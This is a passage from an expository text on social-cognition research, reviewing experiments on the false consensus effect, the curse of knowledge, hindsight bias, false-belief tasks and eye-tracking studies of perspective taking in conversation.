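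A study by Dawes and Matthew Mulford supports the same conclusion. Students in Oregon guessed how the majority of students at Berkeley had answered questions from a personality inventory. According to Dawes, they were quite accurate when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, and had no accuracy when they guessed that it did not. Those who projected more were more accurate, even after allowing for how similar they were to the Berkeley students.

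### Measuring projection beyond the evidence

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is reasonable and set out to measure the excess. They asked each person about many items and calculated four correlations across those items:

- Simple projection is the correlation between a person's own answers and her estimates of how common they are.
- Self-validity is the correlation between her own answers and the actual percentages, and is higher the more typical she is.
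- Accuracy is the correlation between her estimates and the actual percentages.
- The truly false consensus effect is the correlation between her own answers and her errors, meaning her estimates minus the actual percentages.

In their example, 70% of film-goers like each of actors A and B, and 30% like each of actors C and D. A woman likes A, B and C but not D. She doesn't know which of her tastes is unusual, so it makes sense for her to guess that the three actors she likes are the popular ones. This doesn't settle how far she should rely on her own tastes, and the table shows two ways she might use them.

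| Actor | Share who like the actor | Her own answer | Bold estimate (error) | Cautious estimate (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Like | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| B | 70% | Like | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| C | 30% | Like | 80% (+50) | 60% (+30) |
| D | 30% | Dislike | 20% (−10) | 40% (+10) |

Both sets of estimates follow her tastes perfectly, so simple projection is 1.0 in each, and accuracy is .58 in each. Only the correlation between her tastes and her errors differs. It is .66 for the bold estimates, which rely too much on her tastes, and −.17 for the cautious ones, which rely on them slightly too little.

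Using many items avoids a problem that Dawes identified. On any single question, errors lean towards people's own answers even if everyone reasons perfectly, because those who agree estimate a higher rate of agreement than those who refuse, while the true rate is the same for both. Across many questions, a perfect reasoner's estimates for the items she endorses will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and these errors will balance. If her errors still correlate with her answers, she has projected too much. Dawes accepts that people can show a truly false consensus effect in this sense, by giving their own response too much weight.

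### Warnings and feedback

In Experiment 1, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry". They then estimated what percentage of people in general would agree with each. One group received a warning that people who agree with a statement tend to guess too high and people who disagree tend to guess too low. A second group saw the actual percentage after every estimate, a third received both the warning and the feedback, and a fourth received neither.

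For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed. Simple projection averaged .35 and the truly false consensus effect averaged .16. Neither the warning nor the feedback reduced either effect. The truly false consensus effect was, if anything, larger among students who received both (.22) than among those who received neither (.12), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

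In percentage points, these correlations mean that a student's estimates averaged roughly 14 points higher for statements she endorsed than for statements she rejected. The actual rates were roughly 6 points higher, because self-validity was only .18. So the students projected more than twice as far as their own answers justified.

Part of this excess may come from who the students were. They were estimating for adults in general, and students at Brown are not typical adults. If they had been, the variation in the actual rates implies that a gap of about 10 points would have been right. Roughly half of the excess could therefore have come from students reasonably treating themselves as ordinary members of the public when they were not. This would still be a mistake about how typical they were, but a different one from giving a random person's answer too much weight. (An earlier study by Krueger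 and Zeiger found the truly false effect when people judged groups they belonged to, but not when they judged other groups.)

The students also failed to adjust for how typical they were. Those with higher self-validity had good reason to project more, but self-validity and projection were almost uncorrelated (r = .003). As a result, the least typical students showed the largest truly false consensus effect.

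The same experiment supports part of Dawes's case. The students' estimates correlated only .07 with the actual percentages, and when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to .01. The students projected too much, but projection accounted for nearly all of the little accuracy their estimates had.

The failure of feedback is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it first appears, because each percentage was about the statement students had just judged, not the next one. A student who learned how many people like poetry had no new evidence about how many are afraid of spiders. She could still have learned from the feedback that most rates were moderate, and feedback did make the estimates less extreme, reducing the average error from about 22 points to about 19. Over 40 statements, she could also have learned how often she was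 in the minority, but the students do not seem to have done so.

### One other person, and then twenty

Experiment 2 gave people evidence about the very statement they were judging. Ninety-seven students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and estimated how many people would agree. About half of them gave the estimate first. A computer then showed them the answer of another participant, supposedly picked at random, but the experimenters had decided in advance which answer each student would see. The students guessed what estimate this other person would give, and then gave their own estimate again.

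Students expected the other person to project about as much as they did. They thought someone who agreed would estimate 66% and someone who disagreed 48%, while their own first estimates were 66% and 45%. But they made little use of the other person's answer in their final estimates. Their own answer made a difference of 21 points, and the other person's about 10.

The most useful comparison is between students who saw an answer that differed from their own. Students who agreed and saw a stranger disagree had one answer of each kind, as did students who disagreed and saw a stranger agree. If both groups began with the same prior, whatever it was, and gave the two answers equal weight, their estimates should have matched. But the first group estimated 59% on average and the second 47%. This is better evidence that students overweighted their own answers than any of the gaps from 1977, because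 it doesn't require knowing what they believed beforehand.

Experiment 3 increased the number of other people to 20. Krueger and Clement told 222 students about the sandwich-board study and asked how many of the Stanford students had agreed to wear the sign. They then asked the students to suppose that they had met one participant by chance, and that this person had agreed. The next questions raised the number to 3 and then 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. Another 97 students did a similar task in which they imagined drawing 1, 3 and then 20 blue chips from an urn of 100 red and blue chips, with every mixture equally likely.

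For the urn, Dawes's formula for a flat prior gives a best estimate of (k+1)/(n+2) after k blue chips in n draws. If every chip drawn is blue, the estimate is 67% after one draw, 80% after three and 95% after twenty. People raised their estimates much too slowly. Three quarters of them said 50% after the first blue chip, and the average after twenty was 84%.

Participants revised their estimates even more slowly when judging people. After hearing that 20 students had all agreed to wear the sign, those who would have worn it themselves estimated overall agreement at 67%, and those who would have refused estimated it at 52%. The gap had shrunk only from about 20 points to about 15. Krueger and Clement calculated that changing one answer in a sample of 20 should change the estimate by only 4.5 points.

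The starting gap of 20 points was smaller than a flat prior would justify, so these students' first estimates did not clearly give too much weight to their own choice. They erred by giving far too little weight to the 20 other people. If only 52% of students would wear the sign, the chance that 20 random students would all agree is about two in a million. A refuser who still said 52% had either missed what the sample implied or not believed in it. Disbelief is quite possible, because the questionnaire only asked her to suppose she had met these people, and most refusers would have found it strange that all 20 agreed.

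### Real people and a reward for accuracy

Krueger and Clement concluded that projection is a more or less automatic assumption that others are like oneself, rather than statistical reasoning. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2001), the economists Engelmann and Strobel gave people true information about real choices and paid them for accurate estimates. In each session, 16 people made a series of simple choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or a month later with 10% interest. In half of the rounds, they learned what four randomly selected participants had chosen and then estimated the choices of the remaining eleven.

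People still used their own choice as evidence, but they gave it less weight than the choices they were told others had made. This pattern appeared in all five sessions and is the opposite of a truly false consensus effect. In the rounds where people were not told others' choices, Engelmann and Strobel could not detect one either.

Their follow-up, *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (2012), tested whether the way people received the information mattered. According to the 2004 working-paper version, 128 students at the University of Bonn took part in groups of four. Each student had €10 and decided whether to start a lottery in the group. For every lottery, all four members paid €2, and one of them, chosen at random, won €10. The students then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other three groups had chosen a lottery, and received €15 if they were exactly right.

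In the explicit condition, the computer told people how many members of their group had chosen a lottery. In the implicit condition, it told them only how much money they now had, but they could work out the number from the last digit. A total of €8 or €18 meant that one member had chosen a lottery, and €6, €16 or €26 meant that two had. Members of the same group therefore had the same information about the same four choices, and those who gave all four equal weight should have made the same estimate, whether or not they had chosen a lottery themselves.

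In the implicit condition, members' choices differed in ten groups. In all ten, those who had chosen a lottery gave higher estimates than those who had not. In the explicit condition, choices differed in nine groups, and in seven of them those who had chosen a lottery gave lower estimates. The eighth was a tie after Engelmann and Strobel excluded someone who had taken part before, and only the ninth showed false consensus.

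In a third condition, people guessed what their own group had chosen before learning the answer. Of the 23 who had chosen a lottery, 21 thought that at least two of the other three members had done so too, compared with only three of the nine who had not chosen one. After learning the true number, all 21 people whose first guess had been wrong moved in the right direction when they estimated the other groups' choices, and the estimates no longer leaned towards people's own choices. When Engelmann and Strobel combined this condition with the explicit one, the estimates leaned away from people's own choices by a statistically significant amount.

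Engelmann and Strobel describe the attitude of people given explicit information as "others are like me, but others are more like others than I am." They think people in the implicit condition did not realise that their payment contained useful information. Those people spent less time on their estimates than people in the explicit condition (59 seconds compared with 77), which does not suggest they were struggling to work it out. On this view, people rely on their own choice when they overlook other evidence, and the bias has little to do with the self.

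Losing the bias did not make people more accurate. In the explicit condition, 6 out of 48 people guessed the exact number, compared with 10 out of 48 in the implicit condition, and the average miss was slightly larger (3.1 people versus 2.7). People seem to have given too much weight to a small sample. In groups where all four members had chosen a lottery, the average guess was between 10.5 and 11.25 out of twelve, while a flat prior would have justified a guess of 10. About 61% of all participants had chosen a lottery, or roughly seven in twelve.

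### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

Payment alone cannot explain the difference, since Engelmann and Strobel offered the same €15 in the implicit condition and found a strong false consensus effect. The visibility of the information cannot fully explain it either. In Krueger and Clement's Experiment 2, students saw the other person's answer on the screen and still gave their own more than twice as much weight.

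But the information in the two sets of experiments differed in other ways. Engelmann and Strobel's participants learned about three or four real people in the same room who had just faced the same choice, and had to predict the choices of others in that room. Krueger and Clement's students learned about one anonymous person from a database, or about 20 people whom they only had to imagine. The students may have doubted that these people existed or were typical. Studies from the 1980s that Krueger and Clement cite suggest that typicality matters. In one, people took more account of others' behaviour when those others were particularly representative of the population. In another, consensus bias disappeared when the sample that people saw matched the population's actual choices.

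The type of question may also matter. People have years of experience of being hurt by criticism, so they may feel that their own answer about it is better informed than a stranger's, but they have no such experience with a €2 lottery. Some people may also have chosen the lottery because they expected others not to. This would work against false consensus, but the strong projection in people's first guesses suggests that it was uncommon.

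To separate these explanations, an experiment could give participants several randomly chosen classmates' real answers to Krueger and Clement's personality items, and pay only half of the participants for accuracy. If the paid and unpaid groups both gave their classmates' answers full weight, the "ineradicable" bias in the title of Krueger and Clement's paper would look like a reasonable distrust of hypothetical strangers. If both groups still favoured their own answers, people would be overweighting themselves even when they had good evidence about others.

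## The curse of knowledge in markets, tapped songs and false-belief tasks

The curse of knowledge is the failure of a better-informed person to set aside what they know when judging what a less-informed person thinks. The woman at the station knew about the ticket hall and her brother did not, so to predict him well she had to work out what he would do without that knowledge. A student who estimates how many of her peers would wear a sign has little extra knowledge to set aside, because she knows roughly what they know about wearing signs. The name dates from the 1980s, but the experiments began in the 1970s with a psychologist's interest in how people judge history.

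### Knowing how things turned out

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff had students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students then gave a probability to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, but each group was told a different outcome, so three of them received false information.

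Students who saw no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who saw no outcome and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff ran six versions of this test, using four events in all, and made 24 such comparisons. In every one, people thought an outcome had been more likely if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

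Some of this shift could be sensible. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like this one and knows that the Gurkhas won two of them. If she hears of another Gurkha victory, she should raise her estimate above 50%, because she has learned something about such wars. But this reasoning does not apply to his next two experiments. In the second, he told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who did not know. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not learned the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not, so asking them to predict the answers of people who did not know the outcome removed only about a fifth of the original shift.

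Students in the third experiment who had not seen an outcome did much better. Their average guesses about the others differed by only 3.5 points from the average answers that students in that position had given. Fischhoff infers that people answered for others as they thought they would have answered themselves. This worked when they had the same information as the others. The informed students seem to have used the same method, but they misjudged what they would have thought without knowing the outcome.

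His other measure, a seven-point rating of how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome, suggests why. Students who had read of a British victory gave the statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average rating of 5.8, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1. Students he had asked to ignore the outcome showed the same kind of difference. So the outcome had changed how they read the rest of the passage, and they could not undo that by leaving out one sentence.

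When the less-informed person is one's own earlier self, psychologists call the error hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found it in people's memories as well. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

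Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment, on recovering one's own earlier view, with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 Brazilians in *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 preprint, and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. Neither replication tested Fischhoff's third experiment, on predicting other people, which is more relevant here.

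### Trading on other people's forecasts

Economists had reasons to doubt that such a bias mattered. Fischhoff's students earned nothing for being right and never learned how wrong they were, and in a real market people who judge better might set the prices. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested whether payment, feedback and market trading would reduce the bias.

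The experimenters first needed forecasts from people who didn't know the outcome, so that others could try to predict those forecasts. They gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real but little-known companies. Each report contained the company's annual earnings per share from 1970 to 1979 and an analyst's view of its prospects. The students forecast each company's 1980 earnings and received $1 for every forecast within 10% of the actual figure.

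Two months later, two groups of nine other Wharton students saw the same reports, except that the box for 1980 now contained the actual earnings. These students traded an asset for each company. It paid a dividend equal to the first group's average forecast, so the actual earnings had no effect on what it was worth. Each trader began with two assets and $50 in cash. Traders could buy, sell, or sell short, which meant selling assets they did not own and paying the dividends themselves. At the end they repaid the $50 and a fixed charge of $3.50, and kept the rest. They also guessed the first group's average forecast before, between and after two four-minute trading sessions, and earned 25 cents for each guess that was within 10%.

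Camerer and colleagues describe the bias as a weighted average:

Estimate of the other's belief = w × one's own informed belief + (1 − w) × the uninformed belief

If w is 0, the informed person sets her extra knowledge aside completely. If it is 1, she assumes everybody knows what she knows. The value of w is the distance between her estimate and the uninformed belief, divided by the distance between the informed and uninformed beliefs.

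In an invented example, the uninformed students forecast a company's earnings at $3.00 a share on average, and the true figure was $4.00. A trader who has seen the true figure guesses that they forecast $3.60. Her w is (3.60 − 3.00) / (4.00 − 3.00), or 0.6. If she acts on her guess and pays $3.50 for the asset, she expects to make 10 cents but loses 50, because the dividend is only $3.00. If the true figure had been $2.00, with the same w she would have guessed $2.40, and she might have sold the asset for much less than it was worth. The bias can therefore push prices up or down, which helps to distinguish it from optimism or caution.

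In the experiment, prices settled between the uninformed forecasts and the actual earnings. Camerer and colleagues could reject both no bias (w = 0) and complete bias (w = 1). To see what the market contributed, they had 32 business students in Chicago make the same guesses without trading, for $1 each time they came within 10%. Thirteen of them learned the correct answer after every guess, but they were no less biased than the rest. The traders' guesses after the second session showed about half as much bias as the Chicago students' guesses.

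The traders in this comparison came from a different university and had taken part in market experiments before, so they might have been less biased anyway. But the bias also shrank while people traded. In 11 of the 13 cases that Camerer and colleagues could compare, prices were less biased in the second session than in the first. When traders' own guesses moved clearly in one direction, 63% of the changes were towards the uninformed forecast.

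The likely reason is that the less biased traders were more active, so the others saw more of their bids and offers. When Camerer and colleagues asked traders afterwards how they had ranked for profits and for accuracy, most had a fair idea. Traders who had started with less bias than the median made about 56% of the bids, offers and acceptances in the first sessions. That advantage is small, which may explain why trading did not remove the bias. All the traders had seen the actual earnings, so even the less biased ones had to try to ignore what they knew.

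A market can benefit from the curse of knowledge. Someone selling a car with a hidden fault may lower the price because he assumes the buyer can see the fault too. He earns less than he could have, but the price is closer to what the car is worth.

### Whether a w above zero is a mistake

Dawes argued that people are right to treat their own choice as evidence about others, and a similar defence is possible here. The rule that w should be 0 assumes that the informed person knows everything the uninformed people know, but a trader may not know how business students read an analyst's report. If the students have any skill at forecasting, the actual earnings are a clue to their forecasts, and giving the truth a little weight would be reasonable.

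Camerer and colleagues had another 31 Chicago students guess the uninformed forecasts without seeing the actual earnings. Their guesses were not biased in either direction, so the extra information caused the bias. But a biased group can still be more accurate than an unbiased one, as Ana was with the office heating. A person who used the information sensibly would do at least as well on average as someone who never had it, so the defence fails only if the information makes predictions worse.

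Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) compared the two in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*. They showed 66 business students three short video clips, each alternating between two almost identical photographs. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow appeared and disappeared. Each student looked for the difference without help in one clip, and was told what it was in another. Both times, students guessed what percentage of classmates without help would spot it, and could win $10 for a guess within 2 percentage points of the truth or $5 for a guess within 5.

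| Students making the guess | Average guess of how many would spot it |
|---|---|
| Knew the difference from the instructions | 58% |
| Had no help | 30% |
| Had no help and spotted it | 63% |
| Had no help and did not spot it | 22% |

Without help, 20% of students spotted the difference. Students earned an average of $1.21 for the clip they watched without help and $0.45 for the clip whose difference they already knew. They would have earned more without the information, so they cannot have been using it well.

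The lower rows of the table relate to the false consensus effect. By Dawes's argument, a student who spots the difference herself has some evidence that it is easy to spot. Students who read the answer in their instructions had no such evidence, but guessed almost as high. Students who had no help and found nothing, like most of the people they were predicting, guessed very close to the truth.

### Paying for information that does harm

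In the same experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people anticipate this effect. For a third clip, students could open an envelope that revealed the difference, but they lost a 50-cent bonus if they did. Nineteen of the 66 opened it. On average, they guessed that 55% of classmates would spot the difference, and none won a prize for accuracy. The 47 who left the envelope shut guessed 35% on average and earned an average of $1.49.

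An earlier experiment used puzzles that require a sudden insight. Fourteen students tried to solve one as fast as possible, with a limit of ten minutes, and another 99 each predicted how long one of these solvers would take. Predictors earned a cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if they predicted more time than the solver needed. Those who knew the solution predicted 216 seconds on average, and those who did not predicted 281. The solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting the eight who never finished as having taken the full ten minutes. Informed predictors earned $1.46 and uninformed ones $1.77, although the difference could be due to chance (p = .07).

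Another 53 students could tie their own pay to either an informed or an uninformed predictor, at no cost. They expected informed predictors to earn more, $3.43 against $2.77, and 33 of them chose one. Because the information had no price here, this counts against a possible objection to the envelope result, that the 50-cent price made the information look valuable.

Loewenstein and colleagues also tested whether people learn. In each of six rounds, 59 students chose whose guess about the clips would determine their pay, and they could pay 10 cents to use the guess of somebody who had known the difference. In the second round, 37% did so. From the third round on, students saw the true percentage after each choice, and by the sixth round the share who paid had fallen to 19%. Feedback had not helped the students in Chicago, but their task was harder because they had to correct their own guesses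 about a new company each time. These students only had to notice which kind of adviser did better.

The results may not extend to every kind of knowledge. The solution to an insight puzzle looks obvious once someone has seen it, which hides how hard it was to find. The answer to a trivia question can have the opposite effect. People who learn a surprising answer may realise that few others would have known it, and Loewenstein and colleagues say that answers often help people predict how others will do on such questions. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), which also used trivia questions, distinguishes between calibration and resolution. Predictions are well calibrated if they are right on average, and have good resolution if they separate the hard questions from the easy ones. Knowing the answers could harm one and help the other. A teacher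 might overestimate her class on every question in a test and still know which question they will find hardest.

Long experience does not seem to remove the problem either. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Hinds in which people expert at using a telephone headset were worse than those with moderate experience at predicting how long beginners would take to learn to use it.

### Tapped songs and hidden feelings

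The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge, and one of the hardest to check, comes from Elizabeth Newton's doctoral research at Stanford. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers chose from a list of 25 songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and predicted that listeners would recognise half of the songs they tapped. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, which quotes a popular retelling, tappers performed 120 songs and listeners named three of them, or 2.5%.

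The usual explanation is that a tapper hears the tune in her head as she taps and cannot imagine hearing only the knocks. Newton's *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990) is an unpublished dissertation, and it is unclear whether anybody has repeated the experiment. If the 120 attempts were independent, a result of three would be very unlikely unless the true rate was below about 7%, which is still far from 50%. A greater worry than chance is that people who do not know the song might also overestimate how easy it is to recognise a tune from its rhythm. With the puzzles, even predictors who did not know the solution thought that solvers would finish more than two minutes sooner than they did. The two commonly quoted figures therefore do not show how much of the gap comes from the curse of knowledge and how much from general optimism about listeners.

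Knowledge of one's own feelings may cause a similar error. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec called people's tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what they are thinking and feeling the illusion of transparency. *The illusion of transparency* (1998) reports three sets of studies. In the first, people who told lies overestimated how often others would detect them. A liar knows that he is lying and notices his own discomfort, while his listener has only his face and voice to go on. The three psychologists think that people start from their own experience and don't adjust enough for the listener's position. As with the tapping study, it is unclear whether anyone has replicated the work recently, so the size of this well-known effect is uncertain.

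### Where Vicki will look for her violin

In the experiments so far, the informed person had to estimate something uncertain, such as a forecast or a success rate. Psychologists who study children use a simpler test of whether people can set aside what they know. In the standard false-belief task, Sally puts a ball in one place and leaves, and then Anne moves it. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. Three-year-olds usually point to where the ball really is. By about age five, most children point to where Sally left it.

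Many psychologists concluded that three-year-olds do not yet understand that a belief can be false. The children may instead understand this but be unable to ignore their own knowledge of where the ball is. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six on stories with four containers. In half the stories, the experimenter said where the second character had hidden the object, and in the other half, she said only that it was now somewhere else. Three-year-olds had an estimated 26% chance of answering correctly when they knew the new hiding place and a 58% chance when they did not. Older children's chances were between 50% and 60% in both conditions.

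Ghrear and colleagues conclude that the standard task partly measures the curse of knowledge. This is plausible, especially since children who failed when they knew the new location chose it 80% of the time. But a child who does not know where the object has gone firmly connects it with only one container, the one where it started. She might point there without thinking about Sally's beliefs.

Adults rarely fail the false-belief task outright, so Susan Birch and Paul Bloom designed a version in 2007 to detect a smaller bias. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in the blue one of four containers and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Vicki saw none of this, so the best answer gives the blue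 container most of the probability and the red one some, because she might go back to the old spot.

Some participants read that the violin was now in the red container, others that it was in the purple one, and others only that it was in "another container". Those who knew it was in the red container gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there, compared with 23% among those who did not know where it was. They also gave the blue container a lower chance, 59% compared with 71%. Those who knew it was in the purple container showed no clear bias towards purple. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts adults' reasoning about false beliefs when it gives them a plausible reason to expect the mistake.

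The original study had about 50 people in each condition. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven times with 3,074 people in total, some of them students in Illinois and others online workers. Knowing that the violin was in the red container had an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. The effect of plausibility, meaning the difference between people who knew it was in the red container and those who knew it was in the purple one, fell from 0.65 to 0.24. Across the seven experiments, people who knew it was in the red container gave that container a 26% chance and those who did not know gave it 21%, a gap of about 5 points, compared with 11 in the original.

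Even this small effect may not be entirely egocentric. In one of the experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one higher ratings than people who did not know where it was, although that knowledge gave them no reason to. So did people whose version of the story had Denise rearrange the containers but never mentioned moving the violin. Across all seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container did not reliably lower people's ratings of the blue container, the correct answer.

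Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt count this as a failure to replicate, because a study as small as the original would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. They doubt that the bias matters much in everyday life, and point out that adults in conversation quickly take account of what the other person knows. Their result also weakens one explanation of the curse of knowledge. Ghrear and colleagues argue that people mistake the ease of processing a fact for a sign that it is obvious to others, so the bias requires a fact that fits with what they already know. Ghrear and colleagues rely partly on Birch and Bloom's plausibility effect, which now looks much smaller. Their other evidence is unaffected, including a finding that children overestimated what their peers knew only after learning answers that were familiar to them.

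The seven experiments weaken the claim that adults struggle to reason about a false belief when they know exactly how it arose, but not the results from the market or the video clips, where the task was different. Readers of the violin story can work out what Vicki believes because they know that she put the violin in the blue container and has seen nothing since. A trader has no such account of how 51 students arrived at their forecasts, and a student who knows about the helicopter's shadow has no rule for working out how many people would miss it. Both have to rely on how the report or the clip strikes them, and they can no longer see it as someone who did not know the answer would.

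## Eye-tracking experiments on what a speaker cannot see

In conversation, people sometimes have the kind of rule that the traders lacked. If a listener knows that a speaker cannot see an object and is unaware of it, she can conclude that he isn't talking about it. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) tested whether people use this rule when they follow simple instructions, by tracking their eyes to see which objects they considered before choosing one.

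### The small candle

Two people sat on opposite sides of an upright four-by-four grid of slots, some of which held objects such as a toy truck. One, the director, had a photograph of where the objects should end up and told the other, the listener, how to move them. The listener could see into every slot, but between two and four slots had a backing that blocked the director's view, and the listener could see which ones were blocked. The directors worked for the experimenters and followed a script, but the listeners took them for ordinary participants.

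One grid contained three candles of different sizes. The smallest was in a blocked slot, so the director could see only the other two. When he asked the listener to move "the small candle", he could only have meant the middle-sized one. The smallest candle, which he did not know about, was a decoy that fitted his words better. In the control version of the grid, a toy monkey replaced the decoy. Other grids worked similarly. In one, the director asked for the bottom block, but there was a lower one that only the listener could see.

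People usually look at an object just before they reach for it, so their eye movements give a running record of what they think the speaker means. In Experiment 1, 20 listeners each worked through six grids with a decoy and six without. All had taken a turn as director during practice, so they had seen the blocked slots from the other side. Even so, they looked at the decoy, on average, about 0.6 seconds before they looked at the object the director meant. They reached for the decoy in 23% of the grids that had one. They stopped themselves in about a quarter of these cases and moved the decoy in the rest.

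Some listeners might have lost track of which slots were blocked, since these changed from grid to grid. In Experiment 2, Keysar and colleagues blocked the same slots every time and had 40 new listeners help put the hidden objects into them. The results were much the same.

| Measure | Exp. 1, decoy | Exp. 1, control | Exp. 2, decoy | Exp. 2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the hidden object | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
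| Total time looking at it | 0.42 s | 0.18 s | 0.45 s | 0.11 s |
| Median time to settle on the right object | 2.8 s | 2.1 s | 3.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Reached for the hidden object | 23% | 0% | 20% | Once |

The medians show that a decoy typically delayed listeners by 0.7 seconds. The average delays were longer, at 1.4 and 1.8 seconds, because some decisions took a very long time.

These listeners were biased but fairly accurate. In a situation designed to mislead them, they moved the wrong object about one time in six. Keysar and colleagues claim only that listeners are "occasionally" egocentric.

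In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) made the director's ignorance even plainer by having the listener hide an object in a bag. The director then described a visible object in words that fitted the hidden one better. Listeners often thought the director meant the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag, even when they believed the director was mistaken about what was in it. Keysar, Lin and Barr concluded that adults can tell their own beliefs from other people's but do not reliably use this ability to interpret what others say and do. The false-belief task mainly tests whether people have the ability. In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (2026), Apperly, Devine and Butterfill complain that research has concentrated on that question and neglected how well people use the ability.

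### Correcting a first guess or weighing two views

Keysar and colleagues suggested that listeners may first interpret words from their own point of view, and use what they know about the speaker only to correct mistakes. This would be a very fast case of anchoring and adjustment. If they are right, when an object hidden from the speaker fits the speaker's words, listeners should at first look at it as often as they would if the speaker could see it too. They should look away from it only later.

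Other psychologists think that listeners weigh both points of view from the start. If so, an object hidden from the speaker should attract some looks, because it fits the words from the listener's own point of view, but fewer than an object they can both see, even in the first moments.

The candle experiments cannot show whether listeners make no early use of the director's view or partial use of it. They compared a hidden candle with a hidden monkey, and listeners should look more at the candle in either case. Keysar and colleagues acknowledged that their results were consistent with both accounts.

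Listeners took some account of what the director could see before he spoke. In the five seconds before the instruction in Experiment 2, they looked more often at objects that both people could see than at ones hidden from him (0.18 looks compared with 0.05). Dale Barr, one of the original researchers, argued in 2008 that listeners expect speakers to mention shared objects, but do not use this expectation when they interpret the words. If so, researchers have to measure how much looks at an object increase after the instruction, because a hidden object may get fewer looks simply because it had fewer to begin with.

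In 2008, Daphna Heller, Daniel Grodner and Michael Tanenhaus published a different kind of test, in which the hidden object was not something the director might have meant. Listeners saw two pairs of objects, such as a big duck and a small duck, and a big box and a small box. Speakers tend to call a duck "big" when there is a smaller duck to confuse it with. If the director could also see all four objects, a listener who had heard only "the big" could not tell whether the next word would be "duck" or "box". But if the director could not see the small box, he had little reason to call the other box big, so "duck" was more likely.

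When the director could not see the small box, listeners looked at the big duck sooner, before they had heard enough of the noun to know which object the director meant. A listener who began with a purely egocentric interpretation would have treated the big duck and the big box alike. Barr's distinction does not easily explain the result either, because the director could see both the big duck and the big box.

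Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson (2016) offered an explanation of why listeners seem egocentric with candles and considerate with ducks. In a simplified version of their model, w is the weight that a listener gives to the view she shares with the speaker:

P(object) = w × P(object, given the shared view) + (1 − w) × P(object, given her own view)

Suppose that w is 0.6 in both tasks:

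- When she hears "the small candle", the shared view picks out the middle-sized candle and her own view picks out the smallest. She gives the hidden candle a probability of 0.4, which is enough to draw her eyes and sometimes her hand.
- When she hears "the big", the shared view picks out the duck, while her own view leaves the duck and the box equally likely. She gives the duck a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8.

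The listener gives the director's view the same weight in both tasks. Her own view strongly favors the wrong object in the candle task, but favors no particular object in the duck task. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson tested the model's predictions for both tasks in an eye-tracking experiment and concluded that a single way of taking perspective could produce both results. This is a good reason to prefer simultaneous weighing, but a model with an adjustable weight can fit many patterns of looks, including purely egocentric ones if w is zero. The two accounts therefore differ mainly on whether w is already above zero when the listener hears the first words.

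### Attending to the slots or to the speaker

A listener could do well on all these tasks without thinking about the director. If she decided from the start to ignore the blocked slots, she would be left with two candles, or with one pair of ducks and a single box. A listener who reaches for the smallest candle, meanwhile, may understand the director's view but be bad at ignoring a conspicuous object.

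*The director task* (Rubio-Fernández, 2016) used a version of the task designed to separate paying attention from mindreading. Pairs of students at University College London sat at two computers, and one student, the director, told the other, the follower, which object to click on. The follower saw four objects, one of them in a grey cell, and believed that the director's grey cell was empty. In seven rounds in the second half, the computer secretly moved the director's grey cell so that she could see the object the follower thought was hidden. She might then see an orange fish and a blue fish, and ask for "the orange fish". A follower who was thinking about her view would wonder why she had mentioned the colour, since she supposedly saw only one fish.

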